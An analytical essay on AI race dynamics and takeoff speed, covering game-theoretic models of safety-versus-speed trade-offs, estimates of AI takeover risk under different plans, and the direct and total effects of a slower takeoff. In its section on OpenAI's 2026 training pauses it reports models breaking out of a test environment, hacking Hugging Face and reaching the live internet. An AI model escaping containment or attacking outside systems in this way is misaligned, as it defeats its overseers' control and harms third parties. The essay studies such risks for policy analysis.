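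Close competitors do not always race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the firms are tied, both stop and wait when AI is only slightly too advanced to be safe, but both race when it is far too advanced. The wait would be much longer in the second case. If safety research advances by one unit a year, AI that is half a unit too advanced requires a six-month pause, while a gap of five units requires five years.

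In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fragmentation also means dividing a fixed pool of resources. In practice, a new company often brings new investors, and a merger of existing ones could attract government money. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought expects a merger to reduce the number of competitors but asks how much larger the combined project would be. The combined project might also compete harder with China. Forethought suggests that a project created to beat China could find it politically difficult to slow down, even with a bigger lead. Better security would make its AI harder to steal, but China might try harder to steal it. Forethought could not say whether one Western project would mean more or less racing with China.

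### Whether several powers are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If only one AI survives, there is a 10% chance that it is on humanity's side. If a large population survives, about 10% of it will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to form alliances with some of the others, as small countries do. But people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, and the philosophers accept that this risk could reverse their conclusion.

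The benefit of having several AIs depends on whether good ones can protect people from bad ones. The table gives the chance that people are safe if four AIs survive and their values are independent.

| Chance that each AI is aligned | One AI | Four AIs, if one aligned AI is enough to protect people | Four AIs, if one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 0.01% |
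| 90% | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

If developers all use similar training methods, the AIs will probably tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, four AIs would give people the same chance as one.

The AI Futures Project is also unsure whether variety helps. Aligned AIs would find it easier to prove they are trustworthy and could count on human support, but misaligned AIs could break laws and use the forms of attack that are hardest to stop. The scenario's lead writer expects a close race to leave less computing power for safety, but also to make companies release powerful AI sooner to raise money, which would alert the public and the government to the danger.

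This case for several powers is compatible with the model's finding that more firms make the race riskier, because the model covers the race to build AGI and the philosophers' argument covers the world afterwards. Someone could accept both and want one careful project during the transition, followed by control shared among many countries. That would be difficult because the people who ran the project would have to give up a decisive advantage, or its AI would have to let them.

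### The field in late 2026

At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project saw a few companies competing for the lead and thought this would probably continue through 2027. A reader of its scenario counted four or five leading US companies: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and possibly Meta.

By October, the top three companies were very close. Google had gained 23 points in seven months, or about three points a month, so a company three points behind would need about a month to catch up at that rate. Chinese developers were a few months behind in research and had far less computing power.

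These scores cover only released models, so the actual gap between companies could be larger. Suppose two companies started level, and one progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, while the other did not speed up. After a year, the slower company would need about eleven more months to reach the level the faster one had already reached. One company could therefore gain a large lead without any jump in capabilities.

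*The Polarity Problem* suggests that even a small gap might be enough for only one AI to survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which AIs probably arrive months apart but need only days to prepare an attack or a defence, and they put the chance that just one survives at 92% or more. If the first AIs able to attack each other arrive a month apart, the leader will have time to disable the next one before it can start preparing a defence.

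## How much time the leader can spare for safety

A project that is a month ahead could use that month to disable its nearest rival or to test its own system. Only the time it is able and willing to spend on safety work counts as slack.

Suppose a company thinks it is six months ahead but can't rule out that its rival is only two months behind. If it insists on staying first, it can safely spare at most two months. If its investors would accept a delay of no more than two weeks, it can spare only two weeks.

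Slack can therefore change while the number of projects, the lead or the length of the takeoff stays the same.

| Projects | Length of takeoff | Leader's lead | Share of the lead it will give up | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 week | All | 1 week |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years | Half | 1 year |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years | None | None |
| 10 | 1 year | 6 months | All | 6 months |
| 2 | 10 years | None | – | None |

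A government can also refuse to give up any of its lead for safety, like the leader in the third row. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He said the country was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way.

In the last row, two projects are equally advanced for ten years. Safety researchers still benefit from the long takeoff, but if they find a serious fault, neither project can stop to fix it without falling behind.

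### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of this choice. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

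A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, teams don't mind which of them succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

The maximum capability µ shows how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 2, the most capable team could lead the least capable by up to 2 points, while a team that drops every precaution gains only 1 point.

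If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety, s. Suppose one of the n teams lowers its safety slightly, by ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, where e is the level of enmity. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

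The leader comes closest to having slack when every team knows every other team's capability. If the leader has safety s and a capability lead of Δ, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its chance of success if it wins. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team will therefore hold back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

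For example, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 if the enmity is 1, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles that level to 0.6, because the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win, and it would do just as well by letting the leader succeed.

This rule does not depend on the number of teams. A leader that is 0.3 points ahead of the second team takes the same precautions whether it has one rival or nine. Extra teams add to the danger only because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two, which averages µ/(n + 1) with n teams. If µ is 2, the average gap is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

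The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is barely ahead has to cut its precautions to stay there. A team that knows it is far ahead can be completely safe, but no safer, so the safety gained when leads are large doesn't make up for the safety lost when they are small. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

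Adding teams can also lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 10 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

The model doesn't include time, so Δ measures a gap in ability and can't be read as a number of months. In the model, every leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows, because it would lose everything in a disaster and knows the odds exactly. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated might take far fewer. The teams also choose their precautions only once, whereas a real developer can discover halfway through that its AI is more dangerous than it thought.

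### Five plans with different amounts of time

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has roughly estimated how much time different degrees of effort would provide for safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes four plans and a fifth case, Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
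| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. By mid-2026 he had raised the Plan A figure to about 19%.

These numbers are one researcher's judgements, and they don't show how much a year of slack reduces risk, because political will varies along with time. Developers have almost the same amount of time in Plans D and E, yet the risk differs by 30 percentage points. That difference must come mostly from whether the developer has even a few people working on safety. Plan A differs from Plan D in nearly every way. Under Plan A, governments cooperate, spend heavily on safety research and slow the takeoff itself, so the takeoff's duration and the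 rivalry between projects change as well as the slack.

The comparison between Plans D and E suggests that a company with no time to spare still has useful work to do. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

A company following Plan C also has to decide when to use its few months. It aims for a handoff, the point at which people let AI systems take over the work of making later systems safe. It could stop as soon as it doubts it can control the next model, or continue and save the time for checking the systems that will take over. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* favours accepting some risk of losing control early on to leave more time for making the handoff safe.

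If a company with a six-month lead used five of those months at the first warning, it would have one month left for the handoff. But saving the time is risky, because the remaining months are no use if an AI escapes control before the handoff. The choice would matter much less under Plan A, which would give ten years to divide between the two stages.

### Racing at a loss

A leader that would like to slow down may still think it cannot. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a model in which two rivals race to deploy AGI even though each expects to end up worse off as a result.

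The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π its AGI is aligned and it wins a prize, V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs both players D. The player that comes second wins nothing if the AGI is aligned, and suffers the same catastrophe if it isn't. Their expected payoffs are:

- First: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares coming first with coming second. The comparison then depends only on whether πV is greater than I.

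Suppose the first player to deploy an AGI loses 10 by deploying it, and the AGI has an even chance of being aligned. The first player wins a prize worth 100 if it is aligned, and both players lose 200 in a catastrophe if it is not. The first player then expects to lose 60 and the second to lose 100, so both would rather be first. If each player would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe instead, the expected losses are 960 and 1,000, and being first is still better by 40.

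The "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which players race at an expected loss. In this example, it runs from 20 to 220 when a catastrophe means a loss of 200, and from 20 to 2,020 when it means a loss of 2,000. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region without deterring anyone from racing. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back.

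This result requires each player to believe that, if it waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AGI. If the rival would wait too, both players would get 0, which is better than losing 60. The paper contrasts its result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts. If the harm from misalignment would outweigh the benefit of coming first, both can then hold back, and neither has a reason to race. Whether the risk of a shared catastrophe deters anyone therefore depends largely on whether each side thinks the other has already decided.

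The prize also has to go almost entirely to the winner. If the two players split it equally, the second would get the same benefit as the first without having to deploy, so neither would want to hurry.

Racing is more attractive to a company that trusts itself more than its rival. If a company thinks its AGI is 10 percentage points more likely to be aligned than its rival's, winning is worth an extra 20 units to it when it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 200, and an extra 200 when it counts the loss as 2,000. The people who fear a catastrophe most can therefore have the strongest reason to race. A company may sincerely warn about AI and still refuse to give up any of its lead for safety, because it expects a less careful rival to use the time to catch up.

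A lead that the leader can verify is the way out that affects slack most directly. Suppose each year of safety research halves the chance of misalignment, to 50% after one year and 25% after two. With the figures above and a loss of 200 from a catastrophe, deployment stops being a losing bet when the chance falls to 30%, after about 21 months. A leader that has done one year of research could wait that long if it knew its rival needed at least nine more months. If it can't see the rival's progress, it may feel that it has to deploy at once, even if its real lead is two years.

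A leader that waited only until the bet broke even for itself would still take it too early for everyone else. Someone who counted both players' losses would wait about 30 months, and that count leaves out the losses to the rest of the world.

Although this seems to contradict the finding that information makes races more dangerous, the two models agree that a leader is more careful when it knows it is far ahead. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice*, a quarter of leaders have a big enough lead to take every precaution when there are two teams, but only 3% do when there are five. Knowing the size of their lead lets those leaders take precautions, but it makes the others less careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also predicts that monitoring could cause a sprint near the end, because a laggard that sees the leader close to deployment could rush out an unsafe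 system.

### Stopping from second place

According to a 2026 argument known as "pause from behind", a laggard might do the reverse and stop. If it will lose whatever it does, it may as well lose to a careful leader. A laggard that stops for six months in effect adds six months to the leader's lead, so once the leader sees that the laggard has stopped, it can stop too and spend the time on safety.

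Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 40% if both sides race, and 25% if the laggard stops and the leader uses the extra time well. A laggard with no chance of winning would then raise its chance of avoiding a takeover from 60% to 75% by stopping.

A laggard might stop even if it had some chance of winning. If it values its own success at 100, the leader's success at 50 and a takeover at 0, stopping is better as long as its chance of winning is below 25%. If it values the leader's success at only 20, the threshold falls to about 6%, and at 10, to about 3%. A government that expects to be crushed by the winner would therefore have to be almost certain of losing before it stopped.

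This laggard and the one in the suicide region both face a catastrophe that would hit everyone. But in the suicide region, a player that holds back does not make its rival's AI safer. The argument that a laggard should pause assumes that pausing makes the leader more careful, so it fails if the leader would use the time to get further ahead.

The laggard also has to believe second place is worth very little. If takeoff is slow and defence is easier than attack, a weaker superintelligence could protect its owner from the winner, and giving it up would be a serious loss. And the laggard must prefer the leader's victory to an AI takeover, and a bitter enemy of the leader might not.

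Before it pauses, the leader has to know that the laggard has really stopped, which it could learn through spying or voluntary inspections. It also has to be able to restart in time if the laggard does, and to think that a pause would make its AI safer. If there are several laggards, all of them have to stop before the leader can pause.

Some ways of meeting these conditions are themselves dangerous. The leader could race even harder to convince its rivals that they have lost, but if they kept racing, everyone would be worse off. Persuasion might also fail, because a laggard has good reason to distrust a leader that tells it to give up.

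The conditions look hard to meet among the top American companies in late 2026, because the companies are so close that each can reasonably hope to win. A developer that is many months behind and short of chips might come somewhat closer to meeting them. But a country in that position may expect to catch up later, or fear what the winner would do to it.

### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 show how much time one leading company was willing to lose. The first came after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. The company used the time to secure its research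 systems and extend its monitoring.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that only some training stopped. Smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing when OpenAI announced the pause, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold after the two weeks.

The second pause came after a model in training reached the live internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause may have lasted less than a week, since Condon places the decision to extend the pause just after an announcement on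 25 September.

Together the two pauses total at most 25 days, less than half the two-month low end of Greenblatt's range for Plan C. Anthropic's delay to its next model is longer, at least six weeks, but that minimum is also less than two months.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had a lead, since the top three companies were so close. A company that stops for three weeks without a lead has no slack in the strict sense and is accepting that it may fall behind. If OpenAI had no lead, the pauses are better evidence of its willingness to lose time than of how much time it could lose without falling behind.

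Both times OpenAI stopped, it was repairing the barriers that were supposed to contain its current models, not mainly working out how to align a superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that limited disasters will not deter companies from racing. OpenAI's behaviour only partly fits that prediction, since it stopped after each incident but resumed training within about two weeks.

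The model suggests why a company might stop for a hack and still race towards something far worse. A catastrophe that hits everyone is equally bad for the company whether it finishes first or second, so it drops out of the comparison between the two. A hack does not drop out, because it hurts the company responsible more than its rivals, through lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators. If that explains the pauses, we can infer little from them about how long OpenAI would wait to reduce a danger it shares with its rivals.

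Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Companies that are level can all gain time for safety this way without falling behind, but each has to trust the others to stop.

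OpenAI's new monitoring also uses computing power all the time, which a count of the days when training stopped leaves out. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If all its research needed such monitoring and its supply of chips were fixed, a year's work would take more than 14 months. The real delay is probably much smaller, because the monitoring covers only some of the work and OpenAI keeps adding chips. But OpenAI also needs those chips to serve customers. In September, according to Siddiqui, demand for GPT-6 Astra was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

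## Whether slower is safer once the variables are separated

A longer takeoff would give OpenAI more time to find faults like the ones that made it stop training in 2026. It would also give rivals more time to catch up, so each stop would put the company at a greater disadvantage. People who think a slower takeoff is safer usually focus on the extra time to find faults, while their opponents focus on competition from rivals.

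A 2023 online exchange about Altman's preference for an early start and a slow takeoff treated timelines and takeoff speed together. One commenter preferred a late start and a fast takeoff, arguing that a late start gives researchers more years to solve the technical problem, and a fast takeoff gives companies less time to race each other and release unsafe models under commercial pressure. The commenter accepted that a slow takeoff reduces accidents, because researchers can learn from each generation of AI, but worried more about racing.

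Another participant replied that a slow takeoff should also bring warning incidents, which could convince governments and companies of the danger and so reduce the pressure to rush. The commenter agreed but expected, without being confident, that the harm from more years of competition would outweigh this benefit.

The participant also wanted more specific concepts than "shorter timelines" and "slower takeoffs". An early start that keeps China out of the lead matters a lot if the alternative is waiting 30 years, but much less if it is waiting ten. Slowing down just before AI becomes very dangerous is worth far more than slowing down years earlier. The commenter accepted all this. By the end, the two listed nearly the same effects and disagreed mainly about the size of one.

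### The case for a slower takeoff

In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that early safety work may turn out to be useless because nobody knows what form advanced AI will take. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have time to work after they understood the threat much better, which could make their work several times more valuable.

This argument depends on continuity as well as a long duration. If a new method replaced the old one halfway through a ten-year takeoff, much of what researchers had learned in the first five years might no longer apply.

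Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave more weight to public concern. If people could see that powerful AI was imminent, they might support safety work as widely as they support work on climate change, and the amount of safety work could grow perhaps hundreds of times. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord count any takeoff that lasts years as slow, and some of those would be too short for such growth. Even if the number of safety researchers doubled every six months, a hundredfold increase would take more than three years, which is longer than Lifland's median takeoff. The public also has to see the progress. A three-year takeoff inside a secretive company would do little to alarm anyone. Years of visible progress before a takeoff might alarm people even if the takeoff were short.

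Whether warning incidents happen depends mostly on how much AI capabilities increase at each step. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord argued that people learned to handle cars and guns because weaker versions came first and did manageable harm. A sudden jump of five years' progress in one year could skip the failures that would otherwise lead to regulation.

If AI instead made those five years of progress in many small steps, the failures that serve as warnings might still happen, but two incidents that would have been ten months apart would be two months apart. People would have less time to act on each warning before the next failure.

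The argument from regulation depends most directly on how long takeoff lasts, so the number of years matters more than whether takeoff is called "slow". Addison (2021), in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, asked how priorities should change if takeoff is slow. One reply was that it depends on how the length of the takeoff compares with the time needed to solve alignment. A hundred years would be enough, and ten might be if someone quickly found a simple, cheap solution, though persuading every developer to adopt it could still take years or decades.

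Forethought expects a slower takeoff to give institutions more warning of each problem and make them more likely to have AI they can trust to help solve it. It thinks the benefit is greatest for dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent, such as pandemics, and smaller for threats to human values, where people may not agree that anything is wrong.

### The case for a faster takeoff

Whether a long takeoff adds rivals depends on how far behind the leader they are. Suppose a rival is nine months behind. If each project's takeoff lasts six months, the leader reaches superintelligence three months before the rival's takeoff begins. If each lasts 36 months, the two takeoffs overlap for 27 months.

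Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expected a slow takeoff to produce more powers, partly because companies would license their AI to others. But they listed this as a possible advantage, because it would preserve something closer to the existing balance of power for a while and make humanity's survival depend less on any one AI. They were not sure that having several powers was good overall, and more competitors may still make the race to build AGI riskier.

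In the discussion of Addison's question, a commenter suggested that a slow takeoff might instead weaken competition by giving one developer enough time to build a large lead through economies of scale.

Pressure to deploy reduces slack and the share of effort that goes into safety. Addison feared that top laboratories would have a growing economic incentive to ignore safety. The commenter doubted this, because companies want safe products and talented staff, some of whom care about safety, and because a slow takeoff makes small and medium-sized accidents more likely to happen in time to frighten the public. Addison replied with the example of a safe system that costs 10% more to build than an unsafe one. A few small laboratories might agree to pay the extra 10%, but a trillion-dollar company would probably do so only under heavy public pressure. The commenter then suggested that a slow takeoff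 might make shareholders richer and the risks clearer to them, so they would be more willing to invest in safety. Addison found this reasonable.

Much depends on how much extra time and computing power safety requires. Nearly every company might accept 1% more training time, however many rivals it has, but few will accept using a hundred times as much computing power and spending three more years on testing. Research that reduces these requirements therefore makes a crowded field less dangerous without changing the number of projects.

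The spread of powerful models is a separate variable from the number of leaders, because one leading company could license its AI to thousands of users and ten could keep theirs to themselves. A longer takeoff leaves more time for models to spread and for people to modify them. Even if the first superhuman AI is benevolent, it may not prevent others from building a dangerous one. If each new project independently had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of twenty projects would cause one would be about 33%.

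Forethought weakly expects wider use of AI before takeoff to do more good than harm, because governments could use it to make better decisions and to strengthen defences against biological weapons. This benefit comes from takeoff starting later, so it gives little reason to prefer a longer or shorter takeoff.

People may also get used to AI during a gradual takeoff. One writer argued in 2020 that the public would be more likely to dismiss warnings as alarmist, because AI would keep improving without causing a catastrophe, than to treat AI like nuclear power, as something that obviously requires strict precautions. People might also stop checking AI's work, just as they rarely check a calculator's answers by hand.

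The same writer considered two inventions that some people feared might destroy the world. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and CERN later assessed whether its particle collisions could be dangerous. In both cases, people could stop and check the risk before a specific moment. A slow takeoff may have no such moment, so researchers could take each small step without examining the risk closely. The writer still thought slow takeoff was probably safer overall, but only with competent institutions or a good deal of luck.

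### How long the danger lasts

A slower takeoff may also keep the world in danger for longer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models this with a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, which depends on how advanced technology is. Total risk depends on the hazard rate at each level of technology and the time spent there. At a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 5% over a one-year takeoff and 39% over a ten-year takeoff.

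They distinguish this "state risk" from "transition risk", which comes from developing new technology. Suppose developers build ten new systems during a takeoff, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6% whether this takes ten months or ten years. Extra time reduces this risk only if researchers use it to make the next system safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress usually lowers the risk over the long run, because the world gets through the dangerous levels of technology sooner and because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. In a 2025 version of the paper, they find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

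But this result concerns technology as a whole, and the 2024 version includes an example in which acceleration is disastrous. In that example, technology, A, makes the world more dangerous, while safety measures improve only with time, t. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, with k below 1, the total hazard over all future time is 1/(1 − k). When k is 0.5, the total is 2 and the chance of survival is e^−2, or about 14%. Raising k to 0.75 doubles the total to 4 and cuts the chance of survival to about 2%. If k is 1 or more, catastrophe is certain.

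An AI takeoff could resemble this example if AI advances much faster than the laws and institutions meant to control it. If AI also speeds up the work that makes it safe, the general result is a better guide.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the AI case directly. In its model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later level of AI less dangerous. Whether a delay reduces risk therefore depends on how much knowledge it adds compared with the danger people face in the meantime.

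### Direct and total effects

| Argument | Claimed effect of a longer takeoff on risk | What the effect works through |
|---|---|---|
| Better-aimed research | Lower | Duration itself |
| Wider public concern | Lower | Duration itself, if people can see the progress |
| Warning incidents | Lower | Smaller jumps, and time to respond |
| Time to regulate | Lower | Duration itself |
| More rivals | Higher | Number of leaders |
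| Pressure to deploy | Higher | Slack and the share of effort spent on safety |
| Spread of powerful models | Higher | Number of people with access |
| Habituation | Higher | Duration itself |
| Longer exposure | Higher | Duration itself |

Statisticians distinguish between direct and total effects. The direct effect of duration on risk is the change in risk when the takeoff gets longer and everything else stays the same. The total effect also includes any change in risk that occurs because a longer takeoff changes the other variables.

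Let R be the risk, D the duration, N the number of leaders, S the slack, J the size of the jumps and A the arrival date. For a small change in duration:

dR/dD = ∂R/∂D + (∂R/∂N)(dN/dD) + (∂R/∂S)(dS/dD) + (∂R/∂J)(dJ/dD) + (∂R/∂A)(dA/dD)

The left-hand side is the total effect. The first term on the right is the direct effect, and each of the others multiplies the change in one variable by that variable's effect on risk. For example, the second term is the number of leaders that an extra month of takeoff adds, multiplied by the risk that each extra leader adds. The share of effort spent on safety and the number of people with access to powerful models would each get a similar term. The formula applies the law of the total derivative, which *Estimation and Inference on Nonlinear and Heterogeneous Effects* (2017) uses to separate effects in the same way.

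Extra rivals can also reduce slack. The slack term includes slack lost for any reason, and the term for leaders covers only the other harms rivals do, such as starting wars, so that the lost slack isn't counted twice.

People who say that slower is safer are mostly estimating the direct effect of a longer takeoff. They picture the same companies, equally careful, with three years instead of six months. People who say that slower is more dangerous are mostly estimating the total effect, which includes the extra rivals and lost slack that a longer takeoff would bring. Both can be right. Habituation and longer exposure are exceptions because they are direct effects that would make a longer takeoff more dangerous even if nothing else changed.

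A similar problem can occur on an assembly line. More intelligent workers may notice more mistakes, but they may also get bored and make more. If the two effects are equal, a study will find no relationship between intelligence and the number of mistakes. A manager who could keep the work interesting would still benefit from hiring more intelligent workers.

In their essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of an AI modelled on the brain. Such an AI would probably be harder to understand and control than one with a clearer design, so it would be more dangerous at any given speed of takeoff. But it might also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They suggested that people who want a slow takeoff should perhaps prefer the brain-like design, even though its direct effect is to increase risk.

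### A toy case

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how a longer takeoff can be better whatever the field of competitors and still come with less time for safety. A project's safety time is its slack plus the length of the takeoff multiplied by the share of its effort that it spends on safety while advancing.

The leader in an uncrowded field devotes 30% of its effort to safety and has nine months of slack, compared with 5% and one month in a crowded field.

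| | 36-month takeoff | 6-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded field | 19.8 months | 10.8 months |
| Crowded field | 2.8 months | 1.3 months |

The longer takeoff gives more safety time in both rows. But the long takeoff in a crowded field gives only 2.8 months, while the short takeoff in an uncrowded field gives 10.8. At a 5% share and one month of slack, a takeoff would have to last more than 16 years to give 10.8 months.

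The long takeoff does so much worse because crowding reduces both the share of effort and the slack. If crowding cut only the share, to 5%, and left nine months of slack, the 36-month takeoff would tie at 10.8 months. If it cut only the slack, to one month, and left the share at 30%, the longer takeoff would win with 11.8 months.

The direct effect of the extra 30 months also depends on how crowded the field is, with 9 months of added safety time in an uncrowded field and only 1.5 in a crowded one. Two sides that are both estimating direct effects can therefore still disagree about whether slower is safer simply because they assume different numbers of competitors.

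The effects of large changes don't add up. Starting from the short, uncrowded takeoff, lengthening it adds 9 months, and crowding it without lengthening it removes 9.5. The sum suggests that doing both would remove half a month, but it removes 8 months, because lowering the share of effort removes more months when the takeoff is longer. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) gives the simple sum for a linear model in which the variables don't interact, but here duration and the share of effort multiply each other. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) gives definitions that still work in such cases, but the answer then depends on which change comes first.

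### Whether the variables need separating

Someone could object that a long takeoff with few leaders is unrealistic. If long takeoffs give rivals time to catch up, the choice is between a long takeoff with many leaders and a short one with few, and using "slow" to mean both long and with many leaders does little harm.

This is a good objection when the goal is forecasting. Suppose that 80% of slow takeoffs are crowded and 20% of fast ones are. Given the figures in the table, a forecaster should expect an average of 6.2 months of safety time if the takeoff will be slow and 8.9 months if it will be fast. The forecaster doesn't need to know why slow takeoffs are more often crowded, as long as the pattern holds.

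But the same figures could badly mislead a government deciding whether to slow down a takeoff. It might conclude that slowing down would reduce safety time by 2.7 months, but it would gain 9 months if it could lengthen a fast, uncrowded takeoff without attracting rivals or making the leader less careful.

How a slower takeoff affects the leader's lead also depends on who slows down. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its rival and each would normally take 12 months to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. If only the leader halves its speed, its takeoff lasts 24 months and the rival finishes first, after 18 months. If both halve their speed, the leader's takeoff still lasts 24 months, but the rival finishes after 36, so the lead doubles to a year.

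The difficulty of AI research could also explain a correlation between slow takeoffs and crowded fields, because it slows progress and gives rivals time to catch up. No law would change that difficulty. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so any supposed correlation comes from models and analogies.

Some people are deliberately trying to separate these variables. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to spread power across more companies and countries while stretching development over perhaps a decade. Under the bundled view, that combination should leave almost no time for safety. The group hopes a verified international deal would let many projects advance slowly without racing in secret.

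Cotton-Barratt and Ord made a similar distinction between preparing for a takeoff and influencing it. They thought technical researchers could reasonably assume a fast takeoff, because their work would matter most in that case. One more researcher-year would add 1% if a fast takeoff got 100 researcher-years of safety work, but only 0.01% if a slow takeoff got a hundred times as much. But people choosing a strategy should not assume a fast takeoff, since their choices may affect how likely it is.

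Bundling the variables would still do no harm if every practical way of slowing AI affected the other variables in about the same way, because the total effect would then be the right figure for a government to use. But people can check whether particular policies are that similar only if they keep the variables separate.

### Disagreements that remain

Separating the variables doesn't show how much safety time is enough. In the toy case, if alignment takes two months of work, only the short, crowded takeoff leaves too little time. If it takes five months, both crowded takeoffs do. If it takes 15, only the long, uncrowded takeoff leaves enough time, and if it takes 25, none of them does. People who think alignment is easy and people who think it is nearly impossible may therefore both see little value in a slower takeoff.

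They may also disagree about whether more effort can replace time. In the toy case, twice the effort achieves twice as much, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes strongly diminishing returns. At full speed, 5% of a developer's computing power goes into safety research. Using all of it for safety would give researchers 20 times as much computing power, but they would learn only 2.74 times as fast. With none, they would still learn at half the usual speed.

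Applying that assumption to the toy case reverses its main comparison. If all computing power goes into safety research during the slack, the long, crowded takeoff produces as much learning as 38.7 months at the usual pace, compared with 35 for the short, uncrowded one. The margin is small and the inputs are invented, but the reversal shows that the comparison is sensitive to the assumption about returns. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the amount of extra work in a slow takeoff to matter more than having time to do it in sequence. Someone who thinks safety research has to proceed step by step should value duration more and a large safety budget less.

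Under the same assumption, slack is worth much more if developers use it well. During a nine-month pause, a developer that moved the computing power from its capability research into safety research would learn as much as it normally does in about 19 months. If it instead used all its computing power to serve customers, it would learn only 4.5 months' worth.

The effect of speed on competition is uncertain in both size and direction. Ord argues that a sudden acceleration would make companies race harder to reach it first, because a one-year lead could become worth many years of progress. The commenter who wanted a fast takeoff was worried about racing during the takeoff itself. A fast takeoff could make the race both shorter and fiercer. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether companies expect the takeoff to be fast.

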